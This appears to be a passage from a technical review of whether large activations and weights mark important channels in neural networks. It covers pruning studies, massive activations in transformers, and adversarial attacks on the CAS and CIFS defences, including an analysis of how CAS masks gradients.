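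Earlier results from Molchanov and colleagues support this explanation. When they ranked all the channels of VGG-16 together, putting the layers on a common scale raised the oracle correlation from 0.35 to 0.64 for mean activation and from 0.14 to 0.73 for the Taylor score. The poor result for activation size in 2026 may therefore come more from comparing channels across layers than from comparing them within one.

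Safaai and colleagues also compared each channel's signal strength, measured by how much its output varies, with how closely its activation follows the margin between the true class and the strongest rival. Within a layer, the two were almost uncorrelated (0.012 on average), so channels with strong signals were no more likely than those with weak signals to track whether the network classified the image correctly. Yet pruning scores based on signal strength and overlap with other channels did better on all three networks than scores based on how closely a channel follows the margin.

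They argue that the effect of pruning a channel depends on whether other channels can do the same work. They removed 2,720 channels one at a time, without retraining. When a removal did noticeable damage, they replaced the missing channel with an estimate computed from eight others in its layer. This helped in 84% of cases and repaired a median of 69% of the damage. Neither a channel's activation size nor its individual Taylor score gives any information about such substitutes.

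Combining activation size with weight size can improve the ranking. *CORP* (2026) compared several rankings for pruning half of DeiT-Base, a vision transformer. The best ranking used both activation energy, which measures how large a channel's output is, and the size of the weights. It beat rankings by either measure alone and by how often each channel was active. This is consistent with how a linear layer works, since each input contributes its activation times a weight. The comparison did not include a gradient-based score.

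### When weight size is meaningful

Batch normalisation makes the size of a filter's weights partly arbitrary, because multiplying them all by a constant has almost no effect on the normalised output. When Safaai and colleagues rescaled filters in this way, the networks gave the same prediction as before on 99.9% of images, but the old and new rankings by filter weights had a correlation of only 0.14. Rankings by the variance of activations before normalisation also changed greatly, while rankings by the variance after normalisation stayed the same.

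Training does not set these scales at random, and some kinds of training make weight size more informative. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) removed many combinations of neurons from small fully connected networks trained on MNIST and calculated each neuron's average contribution, known as its Shapley value. They then compared this value with the average size of the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights.

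There was almost no correlation when the network had about 50 neurons, just enough for the task, and training had no penalty on large weights. The correlation rose when the network had more neurons than it needed. It was high at every network size with an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute size of the weights to the loss. Dixit and colleagues suggest that such penalties push unneeded weights towards zero, so the weights that stay large are the ones the network needs.

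### Single weights instead of channels

Chen, Yin and colleagues ask the same question about individual weights in *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* They call each weight a "neuron". A single filter in the last block of ResNet-18 has 4,608 weights, so their results do not directly show whether channels with large weights are important.

They trained LeNet-5 (a small early network), ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and on Mini-ImageNet, a set of 60,000 images in 100 classes. They then sorted each network's weights by absolute size and divided them into ten equal groups.

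The first experiment set each weight to zero in turn and measured the effect on accuracy. At most about 25% of the weights in the largest tenth were also in the tenth whose removal reduced accuracy most. Two unrelated rankings would overlap by about 10%, so a weight's size carries some information about its importance. The true overlap may be higher than 25%, because noise in single-weight ablation pulls the measured overlap towards chance.

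The second experiment altered a group of weights at once, by adding or subtracting a constant or by multiplying or dividing. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy ResNet-18 lost on CIFAR-10.

| Operation | Largest 10% | Next 10% | Smallest 10% | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 45.2 | 14.7 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| Subtract | 38.4 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 7.4 |
| Multiply | 74.4 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
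| Divide | 79.3 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 3.3 |

The paper's abstract reports accuracy losses of 45% to 80% "under certain operations", compared with 3% to 7% for random weights. Across both ResNets and both datasets, altering the largest tenth of the weights lowered accuracy by 15.7 to 79.3 points.

Multiplying and dividing exaggerate the difference because they change large weights by more than small ones. Doubling a weight of 0.5 adds 0.5, while doubling a weight of 0.01 adds only 0.01. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat adding and subtracting as the fairer test. In that test, the largest weights were still usually the most sensitive. The exception was subtraction in ResNet-18 on Mini-ImageNet, where changing each of three groups of smaller weights lowered accuracy by 21.4 points and changing the largest tenth lowered it by 15.7. The drops for the three smaller-weight groups are identical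 to two decimal places, which makes them hard to interpret.

Chen and colleagues used a single ranking for the whole network, so differences between layers may also affect the result. Molchanov and colleagues found that ranking by raw weight size tends to place the early layers of VGG-16 highest. If the same holds here, part of the damage may come from disturbing early layers, on which all later layers depend.

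In the third experiment, Chen and colleagues set one group of weights to zero, kept it there and retrained the rest of the network for 20 epochs, or passes through the training data. Both ResNets stayed at about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is chance, after losing the largest tenth of their weights. (The abstract describes a milder loss, of 10% to 20% below the baseline.) The networks recovered from losing any other tenth. When the researchers divided the largest tenth into narrower bands, the lasting damage was concentrated around the top 0.1% of weights, and the ResNets recovered almost fully from losing the other bands.

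Chen and colleagues caution that removing the largest weights also removes much of the network's capacity, and they report no variance estimates. The results suggest that a very small set of large weights is indispensable and most other large weights are replaceable.

### Large channels on new tasks

A channel's activation size reflects the task on which the network was trained. Luo, Xu and Xu (2022), in *Channel Importance Matters in Few-Shot Image Classification*, studied what happens when the task changes. In few-shot classification, a trained network sorts images into new classes after seeing only a few labelled examples of each. Their main tests used five new classes with five examples each.

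At test time, Luo and colleagues replaced every pooled activation λ above zero with

φ(λ) = 1 / (ln(1/λ + 1))^1.3

and left zeros unchanged. This function keeps the order of the channels but narrows the gaps between them. An activation of 0.3 becomes about 0.61 and one of 0.003 becomes about 0.10, so a ratio of 100 to 1 shrinks to about 6 to 1.

Across 19 test datasets, this change raised accuracy by 0.5 to 7.5 percentage points, averaged over 11 combinations of network and training method. The largest average gain was on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters. When the test images came from the same kind of task as the training images, the change did not help and sometimes reduced accuracy.

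To explain the gains, Luo and colleagues worked out how large each channel ought to be for telling two classes apart. They first scaled every channel to the same average, then minimised an upper bound on the error of a classifier that picks the class with the nearest average activations. Assuming that the channels are uncorrelated, the best size for a channel is proportional to

|μ₁ − μ₂| / (σ₁ + σ₂)

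where μ₁ and μ₂ are its averages for the two classes and σ₁ and σ₂ measure its spread within each class. A channel should be large if it separates the classes cleanly, however active it was before.

In one example, a network trained on general photographs had to distinguish two apple diseases. One large channel's average differed by only about 0.03 between the diseases, while its variances within them were 0.13 and 0.11. A smaller channel's average differed by 0.13, with variances of 0.03 and 0.08. The smaller channel separated the diseases better, but the larger one had more influence on the distances between images. Damping large channels reduces this mismatch between a channel's influence and its usefulness.

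The ideal sizes, which require knowledge of the test classes, raised average accuracy on two-class tasks from 80.7% to 87.7%, and the simple function raised it to 83.1%. On most new datasets, the ideal sizes made many small channels at least ten times larger and shrank large ones by a factor of five. The ideal and actual sizes were much closer on the training data, so activation size was a better guide to importance there.

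Large channels cause this problem mainly when the classifier can't learn to discount them. A linear classifier gained less from the damping when it was trained on more labelled images, because it could adjust its weights. Fine-tuning the whole network removed the benefit. This may be why mean activation was a moderate guide in the bird and flower networks of Molchanov and colleagues, which had been fine-tuned on their new tasks.

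### Where size is a usable guide

Activation size is most defensible as a rough guide to a channel's importance within a single layer near the output, when measured after any normalisation in a network trained or fine-tuned on the task. Even then it needs checking against ablation or a Taylor score, since it failed in AlexNet on ImageNet. It is a poor basis for comparing layers, judging channels that matter for only a few classes, or choosing channels for a task the network has never learned. Weight size is more useful when training penalises large weights, but batch normalisation can make it meaningless for whole filters.

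Even the better rankings can miss channels that matter for adversarial vulnerability. A channel that is inactive on ordinary images, like channel 4 in the four-channel example, has a Taylor score of zero, so the Taylor score, like ablation, fails to identify it as a target for attack.

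## Extremely large activations in transformers

The channel studies so far mostly use convolutional networks. Transformers, the architecture behind language models and many recent image classifiers, allow a more extreme test because a few of their activations can be thousands of times larger than the rest. If large activations carried the most information about the input, these should carry a great deal.

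A vision transformer (ViT) cuts a picture into patches and represents each patch as a token, a list of numbers called features. In ViT-L, a common large version, each token has 1,024 features. A single feature position across all tokens is the counterpart of a channel. Most vision transformers also have a class token, which represents no patch and collects information for classification. In each layer, an attention step mixes information between tokens, and then a small fully connected network processes each token separately. Both steps add their result to the token instead of replacing it, so a very large value that appears in one layer can persist through many later ones.

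### How large, how few and where

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median in the same layer. In LLaMA2-7B, they found at most four massive activations among the roughly 40,000 activations in a layer's output for a short text. The largest was 2,622, about 13,000 times the median of 0.2. The massive activations occurred in only two of the model's 4,096 feature positions, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appeared suddenly in layer 2 and kept nearly the same value until layer 30 of 32.

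Sun and colleagues also found massive activations in the ViT-L versions of CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone. Each model had fewer than four per picture, in fixed feature positions but in patches that varied between pictures. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that the tokens that receive the most attention in vision transformers often have massive activations and tend to lie on uniform backgrounds. Some vision transformers, including the smallest DINOv2 model, have no massive activations.

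Dettmers and colleagues had already studied a related problem, "outlier features", in *LLM.int8()* (2022), which describes a way to run language models with 8-bit numbers. Eight bits allow only 256 different values, so one very large number forces wide gaps between them, and small numbers round to zero. An outlier feature is a feature position that is large on many tokens, so it resembles a highly active channel more than a massive activation does. Sun and colleagues applied the criteria from *LLM.int8()*, which include a magnitude above 6 on at least 6% of tokens, and found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. None coincided with the positions of the massive activations.

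### Zero against the mean

To find out what massive activations do, Sun and colleagues set them to a fixed value in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the network run as usual. They tried both zero and each activation's average over many inputs. In CLIP, they changed only the two largest of the roughly 263,000 activations in that layer.

| Model and measure | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
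|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy on five tasks | 68.95% | 36.75% | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B, average accuracy on five tasks | 71.94% | 37.50% | 71.92% |
| LLaMA2-13B, perplexity on Wikipedia text | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |
| CLIP ViT-L, ImageNet accuracy | 75.5% | 59.8% | 75.5% |

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better. Sun and colleagues give the ImageNet figures for layer 13. These figures are "zero-shot", meaning that CLIP compares each picture with the class names and hasn't been trained on ImageNet's labels. In the language models, setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero did no harm.

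Setting an activation to its mean removes only its variation between inputs, which is small here. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation averaged 2,557 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141, or about 6% of the mean. The model fails without the large value but performs as well as the original when the value is the same for every text. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as constant bias terms.

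A massive activation can therefore be indispensable even though its size carries little information about the input. Morcos and colleagues found the opposite pattern in convolutional channels on CIFAR-10, where fixing channels at their mean did more damage than setting them to zero.

### Why removing a constant does so much damage

Part of the explanation is normalisation. Before each attention step, the network rescales every token. LLaMA2 does this by dividing each feature by the token's root mean square:

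x̄ᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / √((1/d) · Σ xⱼ²)

where d is the number of features and gᵢ is a learned constant. Suppose a token has 4,096 features, two of them at 2,557 and −1,507 and the rest mostly below 1. The divisor is about 46. If we ignore gᵢ, the two massive values become 55 and −32, and an ordinary value of 0.2 becomes 0.004. The token now looks almost the same whatever the text was. If the largest value rises by one standard deviation, to 2,698, its normalised value rises by only about 1%.

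If both massive values are set to zero and the remaining features have a root mean square of 0.5, the ordinary value of 0.2 normalizes to 0.4, about 90 times larger than before. Zeroing therefore removes a constant and also amplifies the other features, which the constant had been suppressing. Some of the damage in the table may come from this amplification, which does not occur when the activations are set to their mean.

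Attention also uses the constant. Each token spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens it attends to, and Sun and colleagues found that most of this weight goes to tokens with massive activations. Those tokens add nearly the same vector to every other token. To test whether the need for this constant produces massive activations, Sun and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, with an extra learned key and value in each attention head to supply the constant directly. The model developed no massive activations and predicted text as well as the standard version. Three other ways of adding a bias did not prevent massive activations, so the form of the bias matters.

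In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested the tokens that attract most attention in pretrained vision transformers and found two kinds. Some contribute almost nothing, which lets an attention head leave the other tokens unchanged. Others add a substantial shared vector. Deleting that vector considerably changed the network's final representation of the patches. Replacing it with its average, or with the corresponding vector from another picture, had a much smaller effect than replacing it with the vector of an ordinary token. The shared vector is therefore needed but largely independent of the picture. The test measured changes in representations, and accuracy may not change by the same amount.

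### Where they come from in vision transformers

The mean test is incomplete for vision transformers. It fixes the size of a massive activation but leaves it on the patch where it appeared, and that location could still carry information about the image.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, closed most of this gap by moving the activations. They studied tokens with an unusually large norm (overall size) in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, an open version of CLIP. Over 1,000 ImageNet pictures, these tokens first appeared after the fully connected part of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active on them. They searched the layers up to that point for such neurons, which they call register neurons. When they copied the neurons' highest activation to another patch and set the neurons to zero everywhere else, the large-norm token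 appeared at the chosen patch.

They then added a blank token outside the picture and moved the large values there. ImageNet accuracy stayed at 71.3%. When they set the register neurons to zero instead of moving the values, accuracy fell by about 20%. This model needs the large values somewhere, but not on any particular patch.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found a similar switch in language models, a single feature at the input of one fully connected block that controls whether a token becomes massive. Models that combine vision and language can inherit the phenomenon from the language model they were built from. *Mind the Spike* (2026) reports that image tokens in such models become massive in the same feature positions as the original language model's text tokens.

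Researchers disagree about whether the large tokens also store information about the picture. Darcet and colleagues, who first described them in vision transformers, thought they store information about the whole picture, and proposed adding extra tokens, called "registers", to take over this role. A simple classifier can predict the picture's class from a large token alone, which supports this view. In DINOv2 ViT-L, Jiang and colleagues reached 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet this way, compared with 73.3% from a central patch and 85.6% from the class token. In the version trained with registers, they reached 83.1% from a register.

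Sun and colleagues instead replaced every feature of every register, in every layer, with its average over 10,000 images, and the accuracy of the ViT-L version fell only from 86.3% to 86.2%. So the registers contain information about the class, but the network hardly uses it for classification. That information may also lie in a token's ordinary features rather than its massive ones. The large tokens may even slightly hinder classification by the last layer, since *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports a small gain in ImageNet accuracy from masking them there along with other artefact tokens.

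### Massive activations under attack

Two papers examine massive activations under adversarial attack. In *Robustness Tokens*, Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025) attacked three ViT-L models with 30 steps of PGD and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attack aimed to change the model's features as much as possible, not to produce a particular wrong class. They recorded the largest activation in each layer for one image and its attacked version. The attack greatly reduced the massive activations in OpenCLIP and DINOv2. In DeiT-III, which was trained with class labels, it slightly increased them, mainly in the last few layers.

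Pulfer and colleagues conclude that attacks take advantage of massive activations. One picture per model is little evidence for this, and the change could be a side effect of an attack that disrupts features in general. Attacks can also succeed without massive activations. Sun and colleagues found none in the smallest DINOv2 model, yet in Pulfer and colleagues' experiments PGD reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 80.0% to 0.0%.

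Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, argue that massive activations make networks more robust. A ReLU unit switches on or off when its weighted sum crosses zero, and the distance from an input x to that boundary is

|w · x + b| / ‖w‖

For a unit with weights 0.6 and 0.8 and no bias, the input (1, −0.5) is 0.2 from the switching point, so a small disturbance can switch the unit off. The input (100, −0.5) is 59.6 from it. A large activation can thus keep many units away from their switching points, which makes the network's response to small disturbances simpler. The proof covers fully connected networks with residual connections, but not attention or normalisation.

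In experiments by Fahradyan and colleagues, massive activations and robust accuracy rose together during training in several architectures, including a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation. To test for a causal link, they set the largest activations to zero in trained networks and applied AutoAttack. They measured consistency, the share of predictions, correct or not, that the attack leaves unchanged. The table shows results for a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 and a small language model trained on Shakespeare.

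| Network and measure | Unchanged | Largest 4 set to zero | Random 4 set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, accuracy without attack | 71.9% | 59.4% | 71.7% |
| ViT-Tiny, consistency under attack | 39.8% | 21.9% | 38.8% |
| GPT, accuracy without attack | 63.5% | 26.0% | 63.7% |
| GPT, consistency under attack | 59.4% | 2.0% | 57.3% |

Removing the massive activations made both networks easier to disturb. This is evidence against the idea that very large activations are simply a weak point, but the test was limited. The perturbation budget in the CIFAR-10 experiments was 0.0025, less than a tenth of the usual 8/255. The random control is weak because zeroing a small activation barely changes the network, while zeroing a massive one changes it drastically. A network that has lost 12 points of ordinary accuracy may also be unstable for reasons unrelated to the role of massive activations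 in robustness.

Setting the activations to their mean would have been a better control. If consistency survived, that would mean the constant protects the network. The result is hard to predict from Sun and colleagues' work, because the large activations in these small networks may be different. Fahradyan and colleagues found them in different positions for different digits in a fully connected network trained on MNIST, so they carry information about the class there. Neither group held massive activations at their normal values during an attack, which would show whether the attack needs to change them to succeed.

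Jiang and colleagues used large activations to defend against a different kind of attack, in which someone writes a misleading word on an object. They located the text with character-recognition software and moved the large activations onto the image patches containing it. This lowered the attack's success rate on CLIP from 50.5% to 7.5%. Painting over the text with its average colour lowered it to 7.6%, so the large activations probably helped by erasing what the patches contained.

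## The 2021 finding that attacks activate normally quiet channels

Ablation and pruning experiments show which channels a convolutional network uses on ordinary images, but not what an attack does to those channels. Bai and colleagues compared activations on clean images with activations on attacked versions of the same images. They found that attacks activated many channels that clean images rarely activate, concluded that these channels make networks vulnerable, and designed a defence to suppress them. Later tests support the finding that attacks activate these channels, but not the claim that the defence protects the network.

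### Clean and attacked images compared

Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, once normally and once with adversarial training. They attacked the test images with PGD-20 and recorded the pooled activations of the 512 channels in the penultimate layer.

To compare magnitudes, the researchers averaged each channel's activation over the clean test images and, separately, over the attacked ones. They plotted the channels from largest average to smallest. In the networks with ordinary training, activations were generally higher on attacked images.

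The 2021 study counted how many images of one class, such as the 1,000 test images of airplanes, activated each of 512 channels. A channel counted as active if its value exceeded 1% of the largest value among the 512. The study then ordered the channels from most to least often active on clean images. Attacked images activated the channels more uniformly, and they often activated channels that clean images rarely did.

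The frequency pattern was consistent across the CIFAR-10 classes. It also appeared on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and in a ResNet-152 given 5,900 ImageNet photographs of dogs. The ImageNet attack used a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual size.

The frequency plots also show that attacks inhibited the channels that clean images activate most often. Bai and colleagues mention the higher magnitudes and more uniform activation in their abstract, but not this inhibition. The result suggests that PGD weakens channels that support the true class as well as strengthening ones that oppose it.

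The plots can't show whether activating quiet channels does more damage than weakening strong ones, because the 1% threshold detects even faint activity in quiet channels but misses most of the weakening in strong ones. If the largest activation is 5, for example, the threshold is 0.05. A channel that rises from 0 to 0.1 becomes active. A channel that falls from 4 to 1 changes thirty times as much, but it still counts as active.

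### What adversarial training changed

In the adversarially trained networks, the gap in activation magnitude between clean and attacked images was much smaller, mainly because attacked images produced lower activations than in normally trained networks. Bai and colleagues attribute this to adversarial training limiting how sharply the later layers respond to changes in their input. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, also found similar activation magnitudes on clean and attacked images in an adversarially trained ResNet-18.

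The frequencies also moved closer together, but a gap remained. In ResNet-18, attacked images still activated many of the channels ranked from about 350 to 500, which clean images seldom activate. Bai and colleagues repeated the count for this network with thresholds of 0.5% and 5% and found the same general pattern. They suggest that adversarial training works because it corrects the magnitudes, but has limited success because it leaves these normally quiet channels active.

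The smaller gap may instead be partly a result of robustness. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 still classified 46.5% of the images correctly under PGD-20, so the attack failed on nearly half of the attacked images used for its curves. A failed attack may well leave the penultimate layer close to its clean state. Plotting successful and failed attacks separately would show how much the failed attacks narrow the gap.

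### What the plots can show

A channel that is quiet on airplanes may be very active on birds. Bau and colleagues' ablation results showed that each class relies on its own small set of channels, so many of the channels that are quiet on airplanes probably support other classes. Since only the linear classifier follows this layer, an attack that makes the network classify an airplane as a bird must change the 512 activations to favour "bird". Some of the newly active channels may be bird channels, in which case the plot shows the misclassification one step before the output.

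The result is still informative because the plots show that PGD does more than lower the channels that support "airplane", even though lowering them could in principle be enough for an attack to succeed.

"More uniform" could also describe activation across the whole set of images better than activation within any single image. Suppose an attack causes 1,000 airplane images to be misclassified evenly across the nine wrong classes, and each wrong class has 20 channels of its own. Each attacked image then activates only 20 extra channels. But when activations are counted over all 1,000 images, 180 channels are each active on about 111 more images, so the curve looks much flatter.

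The order of the channels has a similar effect. The frequency plots sort the channels in both sets of counts by their clean frequencies. If an attack merely changed which channels were active, the attacked counts would no longer fall from left to right, even if a few channels still accounted for most activations. Sorting the attacked counts by their own size would show whether activation had spread more evenly across channels or only moved to different ones.

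The magnitude plots average over images of all ten classes, which can hide even a complete reversal in which channels activate on which images. For example, a cat channel might have the value 4 on cats and 0 on dogs, and a dog channel the opposite. If an attack made every cat look like a dog and every dog look like a cat, both channels would still average 2 over equal numbers of cat and dog images. The plots can show a general rise in activation, but they don't reliably show which channels changed on which images.

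All of the plots cover a single layer near the output. They don't show where in the network the disturbance begins.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that rarely active channels are unimportant. Bai and colleagues describe these channels as redundant and "less important for the class prediction", but they did not ablate them. In the ablations by Zhou and colleagues, channels that responded to only a few classes could matter a great deal to those classes. The description is also hard to reconcile with the claim that these channels cause misclassification, because a channel that can do so, like channel 4 in the four-channel example, is unimportant only while it is inactive.

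### How the defence works

The defence is called Channel-wise Activation Suppressing (CAS). It inserts a small module into the network, usually after the last block of convolutional layers. The module processes an image in four steps:

1. It computes the 512 pooled activations.
2. An auxiliary linear classifier turns these into ten class scores.
3. The module selects one class. During training this is the true label. At test time, when the label is unknown, it is the class with the highest auxiliary score.
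4. The module multiplies each channel's whole grid by that channel's weight for the selected class and passes the result to the next layer.

If M(k, c) is the auxiliary weight of channel k for class c, the adjusted channel is

f̃ₖ = M(k, c) · fₖ

The weights thus act as a mask. A channel that contributes little to the selected class gets a weight near zero, which nearly removes it. A weight can also be negative, which reverses the channel's sign.

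The network and the auxiliary classifier train together on adversarial examples. The training loss is the usual loss on the final prediction plus β times the auxiliary classifier's loss. Bai and colleagues tested the defence with adaptive attacks that used this combined loss.

The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the end of training. The C&W attack directly reduces the margin between the true class and the highest-scoring wrong class.

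| Adversarially trained network | Clean images | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| No module | 84.27% | 46.50% | 48.97% |
| Auxiliary classifier, but no mask | 83.42% | 44.20% | 46.27% |
| Full CAS module | 86.79% | 48.88% | 53.33% |

The middle row is an ablation in which the auxiliary classifier is present and trains as usual, but step 4 is missing. Robust accuracy under PGD-20 falls to 44.20%, below that of the network with no module, so the measured gain comes from the mask. These results don't show that the mask helps by keeping harmful channels quiet, because a mask that merely misled the attack would produce the same three rows.

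The gain of 2.4 percentage points is also small compared with the effect of when training stops, because adversarially trained networks often lose robustness late in training. Bai and colleagues report that the network without the module reached 52.01% accuracy under PGD-20 at its best point, 5.5 points above its final figure. CAS reached 54.40% at its best.

The module's position also mattered. Placing it after the second block gave a PGD-20 accuracy of only 40.26%, which they attribute to unreliable estimates of channel importance in shallow layers.

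### The test by Yan and colleagues

CAS depends on the auxiliary classifier predicting the right class. If an attacker makes it predict "bird" for an airplane, the module multiplies the channels by the bird weights and reinforces the error. To check this risk, Bai and colleagues attacked the auxiliary classifier alone. Under PGD-20, 47.99% of its predictions were still correct, slightly more than for the network with no module.

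Yan and colleagues tested CAS more thoroughly while developing a competing defence that uses relevance-based masks. They trained a ResNet-18 with two CAS modules and let the attacker choose how much weight to put on the modules' losses relative to the loss on the final prediction. Bai and colleagues had used the same weight for the attack as for training. On clean images, the network was 86.73% accurate with CAS and 84.56% without it. The table shows its accuracy under attack.

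| Attacker's weight on the modules | One-step attack | PGD-20 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (final prediction only) | 83.17% | 88.45% | 88.24% |
| 0.1 | 58.61% | 61.36% | 62.40% |
| 2 | 56.06% | 49.76% | 50.62% |
| 100 | 56.02% | 47.04% | 46.74% |
| One module only | 55.99% | 45.29% | 43.22% |
| The other module only | 82.68% | 87.87% | 87.72% |
| Network without CAS | 55.11% | 46.62% | 44.72% |

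With CAS at a weight of 2, PGD-20 accuracy was 49.76%, compared with 46.62% without CAS. This gain of about 3 points is close to what Bai and colleagues reported. But when the attacker concentrates on the right module, accuracy falls to 45.29%, which is lower than without CAS.

The first row is clear evidence of gradient masking. Twenty steps of PGD raised accuracy from 86.73% on clean images to 88.45%, so at least 172 of the 10,000 test images went from wrong to right under an attack meant to lower accuracy. Yet the attack on one module found adversarial examples within the same budget for more than half of the images. The network was therefore vulnerable, but the gradient of the final loss led PGD away from the changes that would cause errors.

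The table also shows one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list, a one-step attack that does better than an iterative one. When the attacker ignored the modules, accuracy was 83.17% under the one-step attack and 88.45% under the twenty-step attack. At weights of 0.1 and 2, PGD-100 did slightly worse than PGD-20 despite taking five times as many steps.

Bai and colleagues argued that CAS does not rely on masking, partly because its accuracy fell steadily as they enlarged the perturbation budget, from 79.15% at 2/255 to 2.48% at 32/255. The check is sensible, but Athalye and colleagues caution that their warning signs may not cover every case of masking. In another of Bai's tests, attacking the module's loss alone left 46.27% accuracy, while attacking the combined loss, which included the final prediction, was less effective and left 49.56%.

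AutoAttack gives the same result as the strongest PGD attack. Yan and colleagues ran two of its component attacks on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, and ResNet-18 scored 42.70% with CAS and 44.00% without. A wider ResNet scored 46.55% with CAS and 47.20% without, and ResNet-18 on SVHN scored 39.30% and 40.60%. A 1.3-point gap on 2,000 images is only 26 images, so these results are better evidence that CAS adds no robustness than that it does harm.

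AutoAttack results for CAS vary widely between papers. Bai and colleagues found that CAS raised accuracy from 41.90% to 44.74% at the end of training, while Gonçalves and colleagues found a small loss. *Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks Using Element-Wise Activation Scaling* (2022) reports 65.31% with CAS, against 39.35% for an undefended network. An attack aimed only at the final scores would not target the CAS module and could produce a figure that high. Since any single attack gives only an upper limit on robustness, the lower figures are more trustworthy.

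### Why the gradient misleads the attacker

Neither team explains in detail why attacks on the final prediction fail, but the formula for the mask suggests a reason. In a simple example with two classes, "cat" and "dog", a module with two channels sits just before the network's last layer. The auxiliary classifier gives channel C a weight of 1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", and gives channel D the reverse. For simplicity, the example assumes that the last layer has learned the same weights.

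Take a picture of a cat with activations C = 2 and D = 1. The auxiliary scores are 2 − 1 = 1 for "cat" and −2 + 1 = −1 for "dog", so the module selects "cat". It multiplies C by 1 and D by −1, giving 2 and −1. The last layer then gives "cat" a score of 2 + 1 = 3 and "dog" a score of −2 − 1 = −3. In general, the margins of "cat" over "dog" are

auxiliary margin = 2(C − D)

final margin = 2(C + D), as long as the module selects "cat"

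The mask makes channel D, which is evidence for a dog, count toward "cat", so an attacker who follows the gradient of the final margin lowers both channels. This cannot succeed while the "cat" mask is in place, because neither activation can fall below zero. Lowering D also makes the auxiliary classifier more confident that the picture shows a cat.

Raising D from 1 to 2.1 succeeds because it makes the auxiliary margin negative. The module then selects "dog", and the final margin jumps from 8.2 to −8.2. The gradient of the final margin doesn't reveal this jump in advance, because the selected class stays the same until the auxiliary margin changes sign. An attacker who targets the auxiliary margin instead finds the right direction immediately.

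The same arithmetic could explain how an attack raises accuracy. If the module wrongly selects "dog" for a cat, the final margin is −2(C + D), and an attacker who tries to make that margin more negative raises both channels. If C overtakes D, the module switches to "cat" and the picture is classified correctly.

This is only a possible mechanism, because a trained network has 512 channels and its two sets of weights need not match. It is consistent with how CAS trains, since the mask comes from the true label during training and the last layer can learn to recognise the mask instead of the picture. A related result from Yan and colleagues is also consistent with it. When a version of their own defence built its mask from the top predicted class alone, every attack that fooled the auxiliary prediction also fooled the final one.

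### Why the measurement can survive

Bai and colleagues found that attacks activate normally quiet channels in networks that had no CAS module, so the masking that inflated the defence's figures can't have produced this result. The attack also worked on such networks, as PGD-20 reduced an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 to 0% accuracy in the replication by Yan and colleagues.

That replication found the same mismatch between clean and attacked activations. It also found that adversarial training reduced the mismatch but left around 150 channels far more active on attacked images than on clean ones.

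The plots that show CAS keeping these channels quiet are weaker evidence. A failed attack tends to leave activations near their clean values, so a network that misleads the attacker will seem to suppress the disturbance. Yan and colleagues also object that the CAS paper never shows that the channels CAS suppresses are the intended ones.

The observation behind CAS could be correct even though the defence failed, because CAS may have suppressed the wrong channels and its auxiliary classifier gave attackers a new target. But the apparent success of CAS had been the main evidence that activity in quiet channels causes misclassification rather than just accompanying it. Without that success, the counts of active channels are weak evidence of cause, because they leave out the weights that determine whether an active channel helps or hurts the true class.

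## Channels sorted by whether they support or oppose the true class

Yan and colleagues plotted the last layer's weights alongside the activations, so their study is the most direct test of whether active channels are also relevant to classification. They used what they saw to build a defence called Channel-wise Importance-based Feature Selection (CIFS).

### Activation and weight on one plot

In the penultimate layer, a channel's relevance to a class is its weight for that class. Yan and colleagues call a channel positively relevant if its relevance is above zero, meaning it supports the class. They call all other channels negatively relevant, and these mostly oppose the class.

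For a class such as "automobile", they sorted the 512 channels of a ResNet-18 from the largest automobile weight to the smallest. They plotted each channel's average activation in that order, using CIFAR-10 test images of automobiles and showing each average as a fraction of the highest. They also plotted how often each channel was active, using the same 1% threshold as Bai and colleagues, and repeated both plots for PGD-20 versions of the images. If activation followed relevance exactly, the activation curve would fall steadily from left to right. In the four-channel example, sorting by weight gives the order 2, 1, 3, 4, with activations of 2, 4, 0.5 and 0, so the curve rises before it falls.

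This ordering uses only the weight for the true class, but the network's decision depends on the difference between two classes' weights. A channel with a weight of 0.5 for "cat" and 0.8 for "dog" counts as supporting "cat", yet raising its activation by 1 lowers the "cat" score relative to the "dog" score by 0.3. With the usual loss and a penalty on large weights, training makes a channel's ten class weights add up to about zero. A positive weight therefore means the channel favours the class over the average class, but not necessarily over the closest competing class.

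### Supporting and opposing channels under attack

In the normally trained network, clean images activated supporting channels strongly and often, while attacked images tended to amplify opposing ones. Attacks also weaken the supporting channels, according to Yan's doctoral thesis, *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (2022), which includes the same study. The result for clean images is good evidence that the channels most active for a class generally support it.

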